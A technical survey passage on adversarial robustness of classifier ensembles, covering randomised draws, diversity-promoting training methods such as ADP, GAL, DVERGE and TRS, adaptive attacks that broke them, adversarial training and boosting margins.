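*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) removed the cost and let both sides randomise. In its motivating example, half of all inputs are at 0 and have the label −1. The rest have the label +1 and are split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker may move each input by at most 1. Two rules are available: "left" answers +1 only below −1/2, and "right" answers +1 only above 1/2. Each rule has an error rate of 25% without an attack and 100% with one.

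Choosing between the two rules with a fair coin toss lowers the error rate under attack to 75%. The attacker can move every +1 input to 0, where both rules output −1. But an input that starts at 0 can go either to −1, which fools only "left", or to 1, which fools only "right", so each of those attacks works half the time. If the attacker always moved these inputs to 1, the defender could switch to "left" and lower the error rate to 50%. If the attacker also tosses a fair coin to choose the direction, the defender gains nothing by switching, and the two coin tosses form a mixed equilibrium.

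Meunier and colleagues prove that the order of moves makes no difference in general when both sides may randomise. Their assumptions are mild:

- The loss is never negative and never exceeds some fixed bound.
- The loss is upper semicontinuous in the input, which means that its value at a point is never lower than the values it approaches nearby. Counting right and wrong answers satisfies this for networks with continuous scores, if a score exactly on the boundary counts as wrong.
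- The space of inputs is well behaved, as ordinary pixel space is.

Under these assumptions, the attacker has an optimal strategy, but the defender may only be able to get arbitrarily close to optimal, so the theorem guarantees approximate equilibria. Randomising helps the attacker only if they have to commit first, because an attacker who already knows the defender's odds can simply use the single worst perturbation for each input.

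However, an equilibrium depends on which classifiers the defender can choose from. The coin toss between "left" and "right" is optimal only if the defender has no other classifiers. An equilibrium can also have a high error rate, such as the 75% above.

### Drawing one of two networks

Dbouk and Shanbhag work out exactly when drawing one of two classifiers at random is better than always using the more robust one. Their result holds for any classifiers, any data and any closed and bounded perturbation set. They sort the inputs by what an attacker can do to them. The table gives an example in which the defender draws A with probability a and B with probability 1 − a.

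| What the attacker can do | Share of inputs | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Fool A or B, but not both with the same perturbation | 10% | the larger of a and 1 − a |
| Fool both with one perturbation | 36% | 1 |
| Fool only A | 4% | a |
| Fool only B | 8% | 1 − a |
| Fool neither | 42% | 0 |

The adversarial risk, counted as the share of wrong answers, is 10 + 36 + 4 = 50% for A alone and 10 + 36 + 8 = 54% for B alone. Picking A or B at random with equal odds lowers it to 5 + 36 + 2 + 4 = 47%.

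The general condition for a draw to help is

P > |risk of A − risk of B|

where P is the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either classifier but not both at once. If the condition holds, equal odds are the best odds, and the risk is

(risk of A + risk of B − P) / 2

If this condition fails, the defender should always use the more robust classifier. In the example, P is 10% and the two risks differ by 4 points, so choosing between the classifiers at random helps. If B's risk were 62% and P were unchanged, choosing with equal odds would give a risk of 51%, slightly worse than using A alone.

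Unequal odds are never the only best choice for two classifiers. On the inputs that make up P, the attacker aims at the classifier the defender is more likely to draw, so any move away from equal odds helps the attacker there. Pinot and colleagues' two-network defence, which stronger attacks later broke, used odds of 80 to 20.

With three classifiers, the defender only has to compare ten sets of probabilities for choosing among them: each classifier alone, each pair equally, all three equally, and any one classifier half the time with the other two a quarter each. For larger groups, Dbouk and Shanbhag repeatedly attack the ensemble and shift probability away from the members that the attack fools most. This approaches the best probabilities because the risk is a convex function of them, so any local minimum is also a global one, but it assumes that the attack finds the worst perturbation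 each time. They use the same search inside BARRE, their boosting algorithm for randomised ensembles.

They also prove limits on what any draw can achieve. Order M classifiers from the most to the least robust, and call their risks r₁ to r_M. For any odds,

the smallest of r₁, r₂/2, r₃/3, …, r_M/M ≤ risk of the draw ≤ r_M

The upper limit means that drawing a member at random is never riskier than using the worst member alone. Votes and averages lack this guarantee. The lower limit holds because, on an input where the attacker can fool each of M members separately, the attacker can aim at the member most likely to be drawn, whose probability is at least 1/M. Drawing from five networks with a risk of 50% each therefore cannot bring the risk below 10%. A vote of the same five has a risk of zero if no perturbation fools two of them at once.

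Adding a weak classifier may not improve the best result a random draw can achieve. If three classifiers have risks of 50%, 55% and 90%, the lower limit on the draw's risk is the smallest of 50%, 27.5% (55% divided by two) and 30% (90% divided by three). The limit is therefore 27.5% with or without the third classifier. With only two classifiers, the draw cannot help if one has more than twice the risk of the other.

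### Why independent failures are not enough

A common argument for ensembles is that different networks fail on different inputs, so an attack on one probably won't work on the others. In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply a version of this argument to the Rashomon set, which contains all the models of some type whose performance is close to the best. If an attack works on the model in use, the model's owner can switch to another from the set without retraining, and the attack may not work on the new one. Hsu and colleagues call this reactive robustness.

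On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, more diverse collections of small decision trees were more accurate under attack. The same diversity made it easier to reconstruct the training data from the trees.

A defender who switches models moves last, at least until the attacker responds. Robust accuracy is measured with the attacker moving last, knowing every member and looking for one perturbation that defeats the group. Hsu and colleagues' evidence for switching does not apply to that case.

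Independent errors give an ensemble little protection against an attacker who can try many perturbations. Suppose each perturbation has a 10% chance of fooling each of five networks, independently of the others. The chance that a particular perturbation fools at least three of them, and so defeats a majority vote, is about 0.9%. An attacker who can try 1,000 unrelated perturbations has a 99.98% chance of finding at least one that does.

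Adding networks lowers the chance that any given perturbation succeeds, but a low chance for each one is not enough when the attacker can choose among so many. In this model, the probability that a given perturbation fools at least half of M networks is at most 0.6^M. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so 2^3,072 perturbations move every value up or down by the full limit. The defender would need roughly 4,200 networks to be reasonably sure that none of these perturbations works. The true requirement is less clear, because nearly identical perturbations tend to have the same effect.

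In the interval example, the failures of the 19 spaced rules were not independent, because wherever one rule was wrong, all the others were right. A group needs its members' failures to exclude one another in this way, or at least to make up less than half the votes on any perturbation.

Real networks usually fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. In tests by Mądry and colleagues, adversarial examples made for a separately trained copy of a network did more than half as much damage to the original as a direct attack, although they were not designed to fool both networks.

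Dbouk and Shanbhag tested this more directly. They adversarially trained several networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, each from a different random starting point, and drew one at random for each input. They measured robust accuracy at the 8/255 limit with ARC, an attack made for randomised ensembles. The last column below shows the highest robust accuracy that a random draw from members of this strength could reach, calculated from Dbouk and Shanbhag's lower limit on risk.

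| Group | Members alone | Random draw | Highest possible for a draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five ResNet-20 | 41.9–42.3% | 45.8% | 88.4% |
| Five MobileNetV1 | 46.1–46.7% | 49.6% | 89.2% |
| Four ResNet-18 | 48.2–48.8% | 51.4% | 87.1% |

The draw added about three points in each case, out of a theoretical maximum of about 40. Different starting points evidently do not give networks very different weaknesses. The networks in these groups had the same design and training data, so the results do not cover networks that differ more.

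Diversity can also help the attacker. Hsu and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Yao and colleagues, who found that perturbations computed on a more diverse group of substitute networks transfer better to other targets.

### Does the defender need randomness?

Pinot and colleagues concluded that a mixture can beat any deterministic classifier. A 2023 result by Gnecco-Heredia and colleagues seems to contradict this. They proved that for any randomised classifier with two classes, there is a deterministic one that is at least as robust, when robustness is measured in the usual way, with no penalty for attacking.

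The proof replaces the random draw with a family of deterministic votes, one for each cut-off s between 0 and 1. Let p(x) be the probability that the randomised classifier answers "+" on the input x. The vote with cut-off s answers "+" wherever p(x) is greater than s. A cut-off of 1/2 gives the majority vote.

If the best attack on an input whose correct label is "+" lowers p to 0.3, the draw is wrong 70% of the time. The same attack defeats the deterministic classifiers with cut-offs of 0.3 or more, which make up 70% of the family. If the best attack on an input whose correct label is "−" raises p to 0.3, the draw is wrong 30% of the time, and the attack defeats the 30% of the family with cut-offs below 0.3. The risk of the draw therefore equals the average risk over the family, so at least one member has a risk no higher than the draw's.

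Meunier and colleagues' example illustrates this. With a cut-off below 1/2, the classifier outputs +1 whenever either rule does, and its error rate under attack is 100%. With a cut-off of 1/2 or more, it outputs +1 only when both rules do, which never happens, so it always outputs −1 and has an error rate of 50%. The coin toss's error rate of 75% is the average of these two. A defender who may use votes as well as the two original rules should therefore always answer −1, although this raises the error rate on unaltered inputs from 25% to 50%.

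The two theorems are compatible because they apply to different attackers. Averaging over cut-offs works only when the attacker faces no penalty for attacking, whereas Pinot and colleagues' mixture gains its advantage from attacks whose penalty outweighs their benefit to the attacker. The theorems also compare different classifiers. A random draw may be more robust than every network in a restricted set, such as all networks of one design, while a vote of the same networks, which lies outside the set, may be more robust still.

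The argument fails with three or more classes. For example, three equally common inputs, a cat, a dog and a frog, can be placed so that each pair of perturbation sets overlaps but no point lies in all three. At each point in the overlap between cat and dog, a deterministic classifier has to choose one answer, and the attacker can then perturb the other animal's input to that point. An animal is safe only if the classifier labels it correctly throughout both of its overlaps. At most one of the three can be safe, so the error rate under attack is at least 2/3. A classifier that chooses between the two labels in each overlap by tossing a fair coin lowers the error rate to 1/2.

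This matters less for standard image datasets, where Yang and colleagues found that the perturbation sets of different classes do not overlap. Randomness could still make up for the limits of the networks that training actually finds on these datasets.

A plain majority vote is a cruder way to remove the randomness. With two classes, the vote fails on an input only if some perturbation makes the draw wrong at least half the time, so the vote's risk is at most twice that of the draw. It may be far lower. For example, if the attacker can make the draw wrong at most 20% of the time on every input, the vote is always right, but if the attacker can raise that to 60% on every input, the vote is always wrong under attack.

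Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, give a general procedure for turning a randomised classifier into a deterministic one that is just as robust. They tried it on Random Projection Filters, a defence that places random filters inside a network, and the deterministic version resisted various attacks better than the original. It also always gives the same input the same label, which they consider important for high-stakes decisions.

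The main practical advantage of a draw is that it runs only one network per input, while a vote of five runs all five. But a draw is harder to test properly. On the five ResNet-20 networks above, a version of PGD that follows the average loss left 49.3% accuracy, and ARC reduced it to 45.8%. The draw's gain over a single network, just under four points, is about as large as the difference between those two attacks.

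## Does training networks to be different from one another make the group robust?

Training networks to differ has not so far made the group robust on its own. Networks trained separately on the same pictures tend to share weaknesses, so since 2019 researchers have added terms to the training loss that favour differences between the members. Several of the resulting ensembles looked robust until stronger attacks brought their accuracy close to zero. Ensembles whose members also go through adversarial training keep some robustness, but most of it seems to come from the adversarial training.

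Without an extra term, an ensemble's loss is just the sum of its members' losses, so each network's weights affect only its own part of the sum. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* that training the networks together then gives the same result as training them separately. The methods below differ in what they use to link the networks.

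### Different wrong answers

Pang and colleagues call their method adaptive diversity promoting (ADP). Older ensemble methods encouraged members to make their mistakes on different pictures. Modern networks make few mistakes on their training pictures, so forcing them to make more would lower their accuracy. ADP therefore lets every network favour the correct class and makes the networks differ only in the probabilities they give to the wrong classes.

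For a picture of a cat, the method removes the cat probability from each network's output and rescales the vector of remaining probabilities to length 1. Diversity is the squared volume that these vectors span. For two networks, it equals 1 minus the squared cosine of the angle between the vectors. Suppose both networks give cat a probability of 0.7, the first gives dog 0.2 and frog 0.1, and the second gives dog 0.1 and frog 0.2. The cosine is 0.8, so the diversity is 0.36. If one network instead gave all of its remaining 0.3 to dog and the other gave it all to frog, the diversity would be 1, the maximum.

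The full loss is:

loss = sum of the members' cross-entropy losses − α × H − β × log D

D is the diversity, α and β are weights the designer chooses, and H is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is larger when the probability is spread more evenly over the classes.

Pang and colleagues prove that the diversity term achieves nothing without the entropy term (α = 0), because the loss is then lowest when every network is completely certain of the correct class. D depends only on the directions of the lists, so the networks can shrink the probabilities of all the wrong classes to almost zero without losing any diversity. The entropy term keeps some probability on the wrong classes. With three networks and ten classes, the loss is then lowest when each network spreads that probability over three wrong classes that no other network uses.

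Networks are trained to differ so that when an attack pushes one from cat towards dog, the others lean towards something else. But the loss only controls what the networks output for unaltered pictures, and doesn't directly limit how those outputs change when an attacker alters the pixels.

ADP does slightly improve the group's ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, three small ResNet-20 networks trained with ADP had individual error rates of 9.3–9.9%, compared with 8.3–8.7% for normally trained ones. But averaging the three networks' predictions gave an error rate of 6.56%, compared with 6.78% for the normally trained group.

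### Different gradients

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, worked with gradients instead. If two networks' gradients point in different directions, a perturbation that follows one network's gradient should do the other less harm. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 when they are opposite. Their loss is:

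loss = average cross-entropy loss + λ × log( sum over all pairs of e^(cosine similarity) )

The second part is the gradient alignment loss (GAL), a smooth substitute for the highest similarity among the pairs. It uses the sum of the exponentials of the similarities. If three pairs have similarities of 0.5, 0 and −0.2, they contribute 1.65, 1 and 0.82 to the sum, so training puts the most weight on the most aligned pair.

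Kariyappa and Qureshi claimed robustness only to black-box attacks that use substitute networks. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 0.03 (close to 8/255), they attacked ensembles of five ResNet-20 networks using five substitutes of the same design. The most successful attack reduced accuracy to 8.6% for a normally trained ensemble and 50.0% for one trained with GAL. At three times that limit, the figures were 3.2% and 11.7%. GAL lowered clean accuracy from 88.9% to 84.0%. These tests don't cover white-box attacks.

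It is also unclear how much GAL can add. Adam and Speciel (2020), in *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks*, considered the share of directions in which a small move lowers every member's confidence in the correct class. This share is a half for one network, a quarter for two networks with orthogonal gradients, and zero for two with opposite gradients. They note that separately trained networks are likely to have roughly orthogonal gradients already.

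Two gradients can point in exactly opposite directions, but in a larger group not every pair can. The lowest cosine similarity that every pair among N gradients can share is −1/(N − 1), which is −0.25 for five networks and −0.05 for 21. As the group grows, the ideal that GAL aims for gets closer to the near-orthogonal gradients that separate training already produces. Yet adversarial examples transfer well between separately trained networks, so such gradients do not prevent transfer.

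Adam and Speciel warn that a better score on their measure may not mean a more robust ensemble. Three ordinary networks would score better than three copies of one adversarially trained network, but Adam and Speciel would not be surprised if the copies were more robust. The measure also gives a perfect score to a useless ensemble in which each member always answers with a different class.

### Different weaknesses and smoother losses

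*DVERGE* (2020) concentrates on non-robust features, which are patterns in the pixels that help a network predict the label but that a small perturbation can change. In a group containing networks A and B, one training step for A works roughly as follows:

1. Take a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog.
2. Alter the cat picture, within the perturbation limit, until an inner layer of network B responds to it much as it responds to the dog. To a person it still looks like a cat.
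3. Train network A to label the altered picture "cat".

Network A's loss is its cross-entropy on pictures altered in this way, measured against the original labels and summed over all the other members. Each network learns to disregard the patterns that mislead the others. This is close to adversarial training, except that each network learns from examples that exploit the other members' weaknesses.

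*TRS* (2021) returns to gradients but adds a second requirement. Its loss is:

loss = average cross-entropy loss + average over all pairs of ( λ₁ × gradient similarity + λ₂ × gradient size )

A gradient describes the loss only at one point. If the loss bends sharply, two networks can have very different gradients at the original picture but nearly the same gradient a few steps into an attack. Penalising large gradients makes the loss smoother, so a difference at the original picture is more likely to last throughout the perturbation set. According to *LOTOS* (2024), which presents a later diversity method, combining this penalty with training for different gradients outperformed earlier diversity methods.

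### Why orthogonal gradients may not help

Orthogonal gradients don't guarantee that the group is robust, even when the classifiers are perfectly smooth. For example, an input might consist of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Classifier A uses x₁ as its score, classifier B uses x₂, and each outputs "+" when its score is positive. Their gradients are orthogonal because each score depends on a different number.

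The point (1, 1) is 1 away from each classifier's boundary in both l2 distance (ordinary straight-line distance) and l-infinity distance (the largest change to any single number). The average of the two scores is zero along the line x₁ + x₂ = 0. The nearest point on that line is (0, 0), which is 1.41 away in l2 distance but still 1 away in l-infinity distance. Averaging has therefore made an l2 attack harder, but not an l-infinity attack.

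The l-infinity limit applies to each pixel separately, so an attacker can change both the pixels that A depends on and those that B depends on by the full amount allowed. With n such classifiers, the l2 distance grows to √n while the l-infinity distance stays at 1.

Orthogonal gradients do help in other cases. The table adds one such case, a second pair of classifiers with scores x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, at the point (1, 0).

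| Scores | l2 distance, each alone | l2 distance, average | l-infinity distance, each alone | l-infinity distance, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ | 0.71 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the second pair, both classifiers depend on x₂, but in opposite ways. Lowering x₂ hurts the first and helps the second, so the attacker no longer gains anything from changing it. Cosine similarity is 0 for both pairs, so it doesn't distinguish them. Under an l-infinity limit, averaging helps only at pixels where the members' gradients cancel, and a loss that rewards orthogonal gradients doesn't require this cancellation.

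### Combining weak defences

Doubts about ensembles predate all four of these methods. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) asked whether combining several weak defences makes a strong one. One defence they examined was feature squeezing, which runs the same classifier on the original picture, a version with fewer colours and a smoothed version. If the three outputs differ too much, the system flags the picture as an attack. Its designers had reported 99.74% detection accuracy on handwritten digits, against attacks that did not take the detector into account.

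He and colleagues designed attacks that did take account of it. They first attacked the two kinds of squeezing separately, and fooled the classifier on every CIFAR-10 picture they tried. Without a defence, the attack needed an average l2 change of 0.214. Reducing the colours raised this to 0.945, which was still too small to notice, and with smoothing it was 0.205. The full detector was not much stronger than colour reduction alone. When they combined three detectors that different researchers had designed independently, fooling the combination took barely more distortion than fooling the best single detector. The same adversarial examples tended to get past several defences at once, however different the defences looked. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found a similar problem with seven safeguards for language models. They could not distinguish the failures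 any pair shared from the overlap between two runs of the same attack with no safeguard.

### How the diverse ensembles failed

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined 13 published defences, three of which were ensembles. The table gives its results for those three, and adds the two-network defence of Pinot and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues attacked. All figures are for CIFAR-10.

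| Defence | How the members differ | Accuracy first reported under attack | Accuracy under a stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | Probabilities of the wrong classes | 48.4% | 0% |
| Error-correcting codes | Each learns a different yes-or-no question | 57% | under 5% |
| EMPIR | Numerical precision | 13.5% | 1.5% |
| Two-network random draw | The second trains against attacks on the first | 60.72% | 37.37% |

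ADP's result is the most striking because the perturbation limit was only 0.01, about a third of the usual 8/255. Nothing in ADP's loss hides gradients, and ordinary attacks broke it. Pang and colleagues had stopped three of their main attacks after ten small steps, too few to find the worst perturbations those attacks could produce. When Tramèr and colleagues ran the same kind of attack until its result stopped improving, accuracy fell to 10%. Repeated attempts and a different type of attack then reduced it to zero.

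The original results contained warning signs. Under an attack called the basic iterative method (BIM), with a limit of 0.02, the ADP ensemble scored 31.0% and an ensemble trained on adversarial examples scored 27.8%. This was surprising, because the ADP networks had never seen an adversarial example. BIM is also nearly identical to PGD, but starts from the original picture instead of a random point nearby. Yet on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 0.01, it did more damage than PGD. Tramèr and colleagues took such oddities as a sign that the attacks had not finished. The paper's long list of attacks was weaker evidence than it seemed, because three of them were so similar that if one failed the others probably would too.

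The second ensemble used an idea from telecommunications. Each class has a code word made of zeros and ones, each network learns to predict one digit of it, and the ensemble chooses the class whose code word best matches the networks' joint output. The networks learn slightly different tasks, which should make attacks harder to transfer between them. The ensemble still scored nearly 40% with a perturbation limit of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. At that limit an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, which would leave any classifier with at most about 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes.

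The designers had taken the falling accuracy as evidence that they were not masking gradients. But Tramèr and colleagues found that the code combining the networks used a chain of logarithms and exponentials that made the gradient numerically unstable. When they removed those steps from the attack's gradient calculation, accuracy fell below 20% at the usual perturbation limit, and a more thorough search brought it below 5%.

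EMPIR takes a majority vote among three networks that store their numbers at different levels of precision, one of them using only two bits. Its original accuracy under attack, 13.5%, was for perturbations of up to 0.1, but Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to 1.5% with perturbations of only up to 0.031. They attacked the plain average of the three networks' probabilities. This worked even though the ensemble decides by majority vote, which fails when only two networks are wrong.

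Tramèr and colleagues argued that a defence needs a strong adaptive test before anyone can claim that it works, though they did not conclude that the ideas behind these defences were worthless. Nearly all of the 13 papers had included some kind of adaptive attack, but the designers had often borrowed it from tests of an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one.

### When the attack follows the wrong average

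To attack a group, a tester has to combine its members into one quantity that the attack can raise or lower. If that quantity is a poor guide to how often the group is wrong, the attack can optimize it perfectly and still fail to fool the group. This is a particular risk when the defender draws a member at random, because the attack follows some kind of average that the defender never uses to decide.

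The defence by Pinot and colleagues picks one of two networks at random, using the first 80% of the time and the second 20%. They tested it with an attack that averaged the networks' logits. When Zhang and colleagues averaged the networks' output probabilities instead, robust accuracy dropped from 60.72% to 37.37%.

Suppose there are only two classes, and the first network scores cat 2 points above dog while the second, already badly fooled, scores cat 20 points below dog. The weighted average of the score gaps is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 20 = −2.4, which favours dog, but the defender still answers "cat" four times out of five. An attack on averaged logits keeps putting part of its effort into the second network, although making that network more wrong achieves nothing. The second network's probability for cat is already almost zero and can hardly fall further, so an attack on averaged probabilities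 concentrates on the first network.

Better averaging does not fully remove the problem. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), Dbouk and Shanbhag studied the usual attack on ensembles that draw a member at random, which uses PGD to increase the members' average loss. They proved that for linear classifiers (those whose score is a weighted sum of the inputs), each step of this attack is the same as a step against a single blended classifier, which may not resemble any member of the group.

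This can go wrong with the scores x₁ and x₂. Suppose the defender picks A or B with equal probability to classify the point (1, 1), and the attacker may move the input by an l2 distance of 1.2. Moving it to (−0.2, 1) fools A, so the defender is wrong half the time. The blended classifier weights the two scores equally, so an attack on it lowers each by 0.85 and ends at (0.15, 0.15), where A and B are both still right. A tester who used only this attack would record 100% accuracy at this point, when the true accuracy under attack is 50%.

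Training for diversity can make this error worse. If two members' gradients are nearly opposite, they cancel in the average and leave the attack almost no gradient to follow, even when each member is easy to fool on its own. Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that methods promoting dissimilar gradients can therefore artificially raise the measured robustness of a random draw. GAL and TRS both reward low gradient similarity, so anyone testing a random draw from networks trained with either method has to attack the members individually as well as through their average.

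Dbouk and Shanbhag designed their ARC attack to avoid this flaw. They tested Pinot and colleagues' two-network defence on CIFAR-10 with five network designs. The defence appeared to improve on a single adversarially trained network by about 15 points under the usual attack, but under ARC it did worse than the single network in every design.

### What adversarial training adds

Many designers say their method works better when combined with adversarial training. Pang and colleagues reported that adding ADP to adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD from 32.8% to 36.2% at a limit of 0.02, although the attack again used ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. If a defence makes adversarial examples hard to find, the attack used in training fails to find them too, and the network never learns to handle them.

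A recent ensemble without adversarial training looks much like the earlier failures. In *E-SMAD*, Naseem, Hu and colleagues (2026) train a teacher network on unaltered pictures, then train three student networks to imitate the teacher's probabilities. Before computing these probabilities, they divide each class's score by a number called a temperature. They shuffle the temperatures differently for each student so that the students learn different relations between the classes. The ensemble averages the students' scores.

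Naseem and colleagues tested the ensemble with FGSM, BIM, a ten-step PGD attack and the Carlini–Wagner attack, but not with AutoAttack. The perturbation limit was 0.1 for the first three, about three times the usual limit. The table shows the share of correctly classified CIFAR-10 pictures that each attack caused the ensemble to misclassify, at the highest range of temperatures.

| Attack | Teacher | Average of the students | Ensemble |
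|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 90.8% | 36.4% | 34.9% |
| BIM | 99.5% | 41.8% | 40.5% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 99.5% | 87.8% | 88.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |

The ensemble is hardly better than its average student under any of these attacks, so the students' differences contribute almost nothing. The gap between BIM and PGD is also suspicious. Both took ten steps of the same size within the same limit, yet PGD succeeded more than twice as often just by starting from a random point. This suggests that the gradient is a poor guide at the original pictures. High temperatures may be the reason. Students trained with their scores divided by 20 or more can produce very large scores once the division is removed, and large scores mask gradients. An earlier defence based on distillation, the name for this kind of imitation, had the same weakness.

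Ensembles with adversarially trained members hold up better. Deng and Mu developed a procedure called interactive global adversarial training (iGAT), which they use to improve existing ensembles:

1. Attack the whole ensemble to produce adversarial examples.
2. Rank the members by the probability each gives to the correct class of an example, and pick one at random to train on it, with the best-ranked most likely to be picked. In a group of eight, the best member gets the example about half the time.
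3. When the ensemble is wrong, also penalise the most confident prediction made by any member.

The second step encourages members to specialise. Under PGD, an ADP ensemble improved with iGAT scored 46.25%, compared with 42.60% when the examples went to members at random and 41.31% when they went mostly to the worst-ranked members.

Deng and Mu tested groups of eight ResNet-20 networks at the 8/255 limit with PGD-20, AutoAttack, the Carlini–Wagner attack and a black-box attack called SignHunter. They report relative improvements of up to 17%. The largest gain was from 39.63% to 46.27% under PGD-20, or 6.6 percentage points. Under AutoAttack, iGAT raised the ADP ensemble's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 35.53% to 40.36%, but the DVERGE ensemble's only from 39.20% to 39.48%.

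Their comparison does not include eight adversarially trained networks without a diversity term, so it cannot show how much diversity contributes. As a rough reference point, the single adversarially trained ResNet-20 networks in Dbouk and Shanbhag's later experiments kept about 42% accuracy under ARC. The eight networks trained with a diversity term kept 40.36% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is probably the harder test, but this does not look like a large improvement over one network.

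The results also depend heavily on the attack. When Deng and Mu combined the members by taking the highest probability for each class instead of the average, the GAL ensemble scored 31.95% under PGD-20 but 9.26% under AutoAttack. Testing with PGD-20 alone would have overstated its robustness by more than 20 points.

The missing comparison appears in work by Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Peers*. Their method, collaborative ensemble adversarial training (CEAT), trains every member on adversarial examples made against the ensemble's averaged output. It gives more weight to pictures on which the other members disagree, since those are the ones where the remaining member can decide the outcome. The weight for an attacked picture, with three networks, is:

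weight = e^(μ × |p₂ − p₃|)

where p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities that the other two networks give to the correct class. With μ = 5, the weight is about 33 if the other two give 0.9 and 0.2, and about 1.6 if they give 0.6 and 0.5. It multiplies a penalty on the difference between the first network's outputs for the attacked and the unaltered picture. A similar penalty protects clean accuracy.

Li and colleagues tested three ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.031, using PGD-20, PGD with momentum, the Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack. For the fifth row below, they removed all of CEAT's extra terms and trained the members only on attacks against the ensemble.

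| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 84.19% | 45.98% | 36.05% |
| GAL | 79.64% | 42.56% | 34.70% |
| TRS | 80.38% | 45.74% | 39.06% |
| DVERGE | 85.38% | 48.72% | 44.27% |
| Plain ensemble adversarial training | 85.51% | 56.36% | not reported |
| CEAT | 85.74% | 59.25% | 51.75% |

The plain version beats all four diversity methods by at least seven points under PGD-20, and CEAT improves on it by less than three points. The comparison is not perfectly controlled. ADP, GAL and TRS used a different training schedule and one shared optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights), while the plain version gave each network its own. DVERGE used the same schedule as CEAT, but its members did not train on attacks against the whole ensemble. Still, if rewarding difference were the main source of robustness, an ensemble trained without that reward should not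 do so much better.

Using networks of different depths made little difference either. Li and colleagues tried one group with three depths and another with four identical networks, and neither scored more than 1.5 points above the original group of three under AutoAttack.

CEAT's own figures are a reason for some caution. Raising μ improved accuracy under PGD-20 but slightly reduced it under AutoAttack and the Carlini–Wagner attack, so part of the gain over the plain version may come from making PGD less effective. The 51.75% is also surprisingly close to the 53.08% that TRADES achieves on the leaderboard with a single, much larger network. Li and colleagues report no attack designed for CEAT, and ADP's 48.4% looked just as solid before someone tested it with a stronger attack.

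## What is a margin, and how does boosting enlarge it?

Boosting trains the members of an ensemble one after another, concentrating each new one on the training points the earlier ones got wrong. ADP and GAL reward networks for differing on every picture, whereas boosting encourages a different answer only where the vote is weak. Computer scientists developed boosting for ordinary classification, with no attacker. They were trying to answer a question Kearns and Valiant had raised in the late 1980s, whether many rules that barely beat guessing can be combined into one that is almost always right.

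The members of the ensemble, called base classifiers, can be neural networks, but in the early work they were usually small decision trees or even stumps, which apply a single yes-or-no test to the input. In each round, every training point has an example weight that sets how much it counts when the next base classifier is chosen. The example weights add up to 1 and are different from the weights inside a network and from each member's share of the vote. The vote margin is the correct class's share of the vote minus the strongest wrong class's share. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive exactly when the vote is right.

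### Three points and three rules

Suppose the training set has three points, a, b and c, and there are three rules to choose from. Rule A is wrong only on a, rule B only on b and rule C only on c.

The procedure below follows the boosting algorithm in Freund and Schapire's *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (1996). In each round, the procedure picks the rule with the smallest weighted error, multiplies the weight of every point that rule gets right by a fixed number (here 1/2), and rescales the weights to add up to 1 again. At the end, the chosen rules get one vote each.

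| Round | Weights on a, b, c | Rule added | Vote margins on a, b, c afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | A | −1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | B | 0, 0, 1 |
| 3 | 2/5, 2/5, 1/5 | C | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

All three rules tie in the first round, so the choice of A is arbitrary. A is right on b and c, so their weights drop to 1/6 while a stays at 1/3. Rescaling gives a a weight of 1/2 and b and c 1/4 each. A now has an error of 1/2, while B and C each have an error of 1/4, so the procedure picks B or C. If it picks B, the weights become 2/5 for a, 2/5 for b and 1/5 for c, and C is the best next choice with an error of 1/5. After C, the weights return to 1/3 each.

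Each rule misclassifies one point, but an equal vote of all three classifies every point correctly with a margin of 1/3. No other division of the votes has a larger minimum margin, because giving one rule more than a third of the vote lowers the margin at the point that rule misclassifies.

### If some rule always beats chance, some vote is always right

The example works because of a property called the weak learning condition. A rule's edge is the weighted share of points it gets right minus the weighted share it gets wrong, so guessing has an edge of zero. The condition is that, for some fixed γ above zero, at least one rule has an edge of γ or more under every weighting of the training points, though which rule it is can depend on the weighting. In the example, γ is 1/3 because under any weighting some point carries at most a third of the total weight, and the rule that is wrong only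 on that point is right on at least two thirds.

Freund and Schapire showed what follows from this by treating boosting as a game. One player picks a rule, the other picks a training point, and the first player loses if the rule is wrong on the point. Both may randomise. For the player who picks points, randomising means choosing a set of example weights. For the player who picks rules, it means choosing how to divide the vote. Von Neumann's minimax theorem says that the order of moves makes no difference in such a game:

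max over weightings of ( min over rules of the weighted error ) = min over votes of ( max over points of the share of wrong votes )

Under the weak learning condition, the left side is at most (1 − γ)/2, so the right side is too. Therefore, some vote has at most that share of wrong votes at every point, which means its margin is at least γ everywhere.

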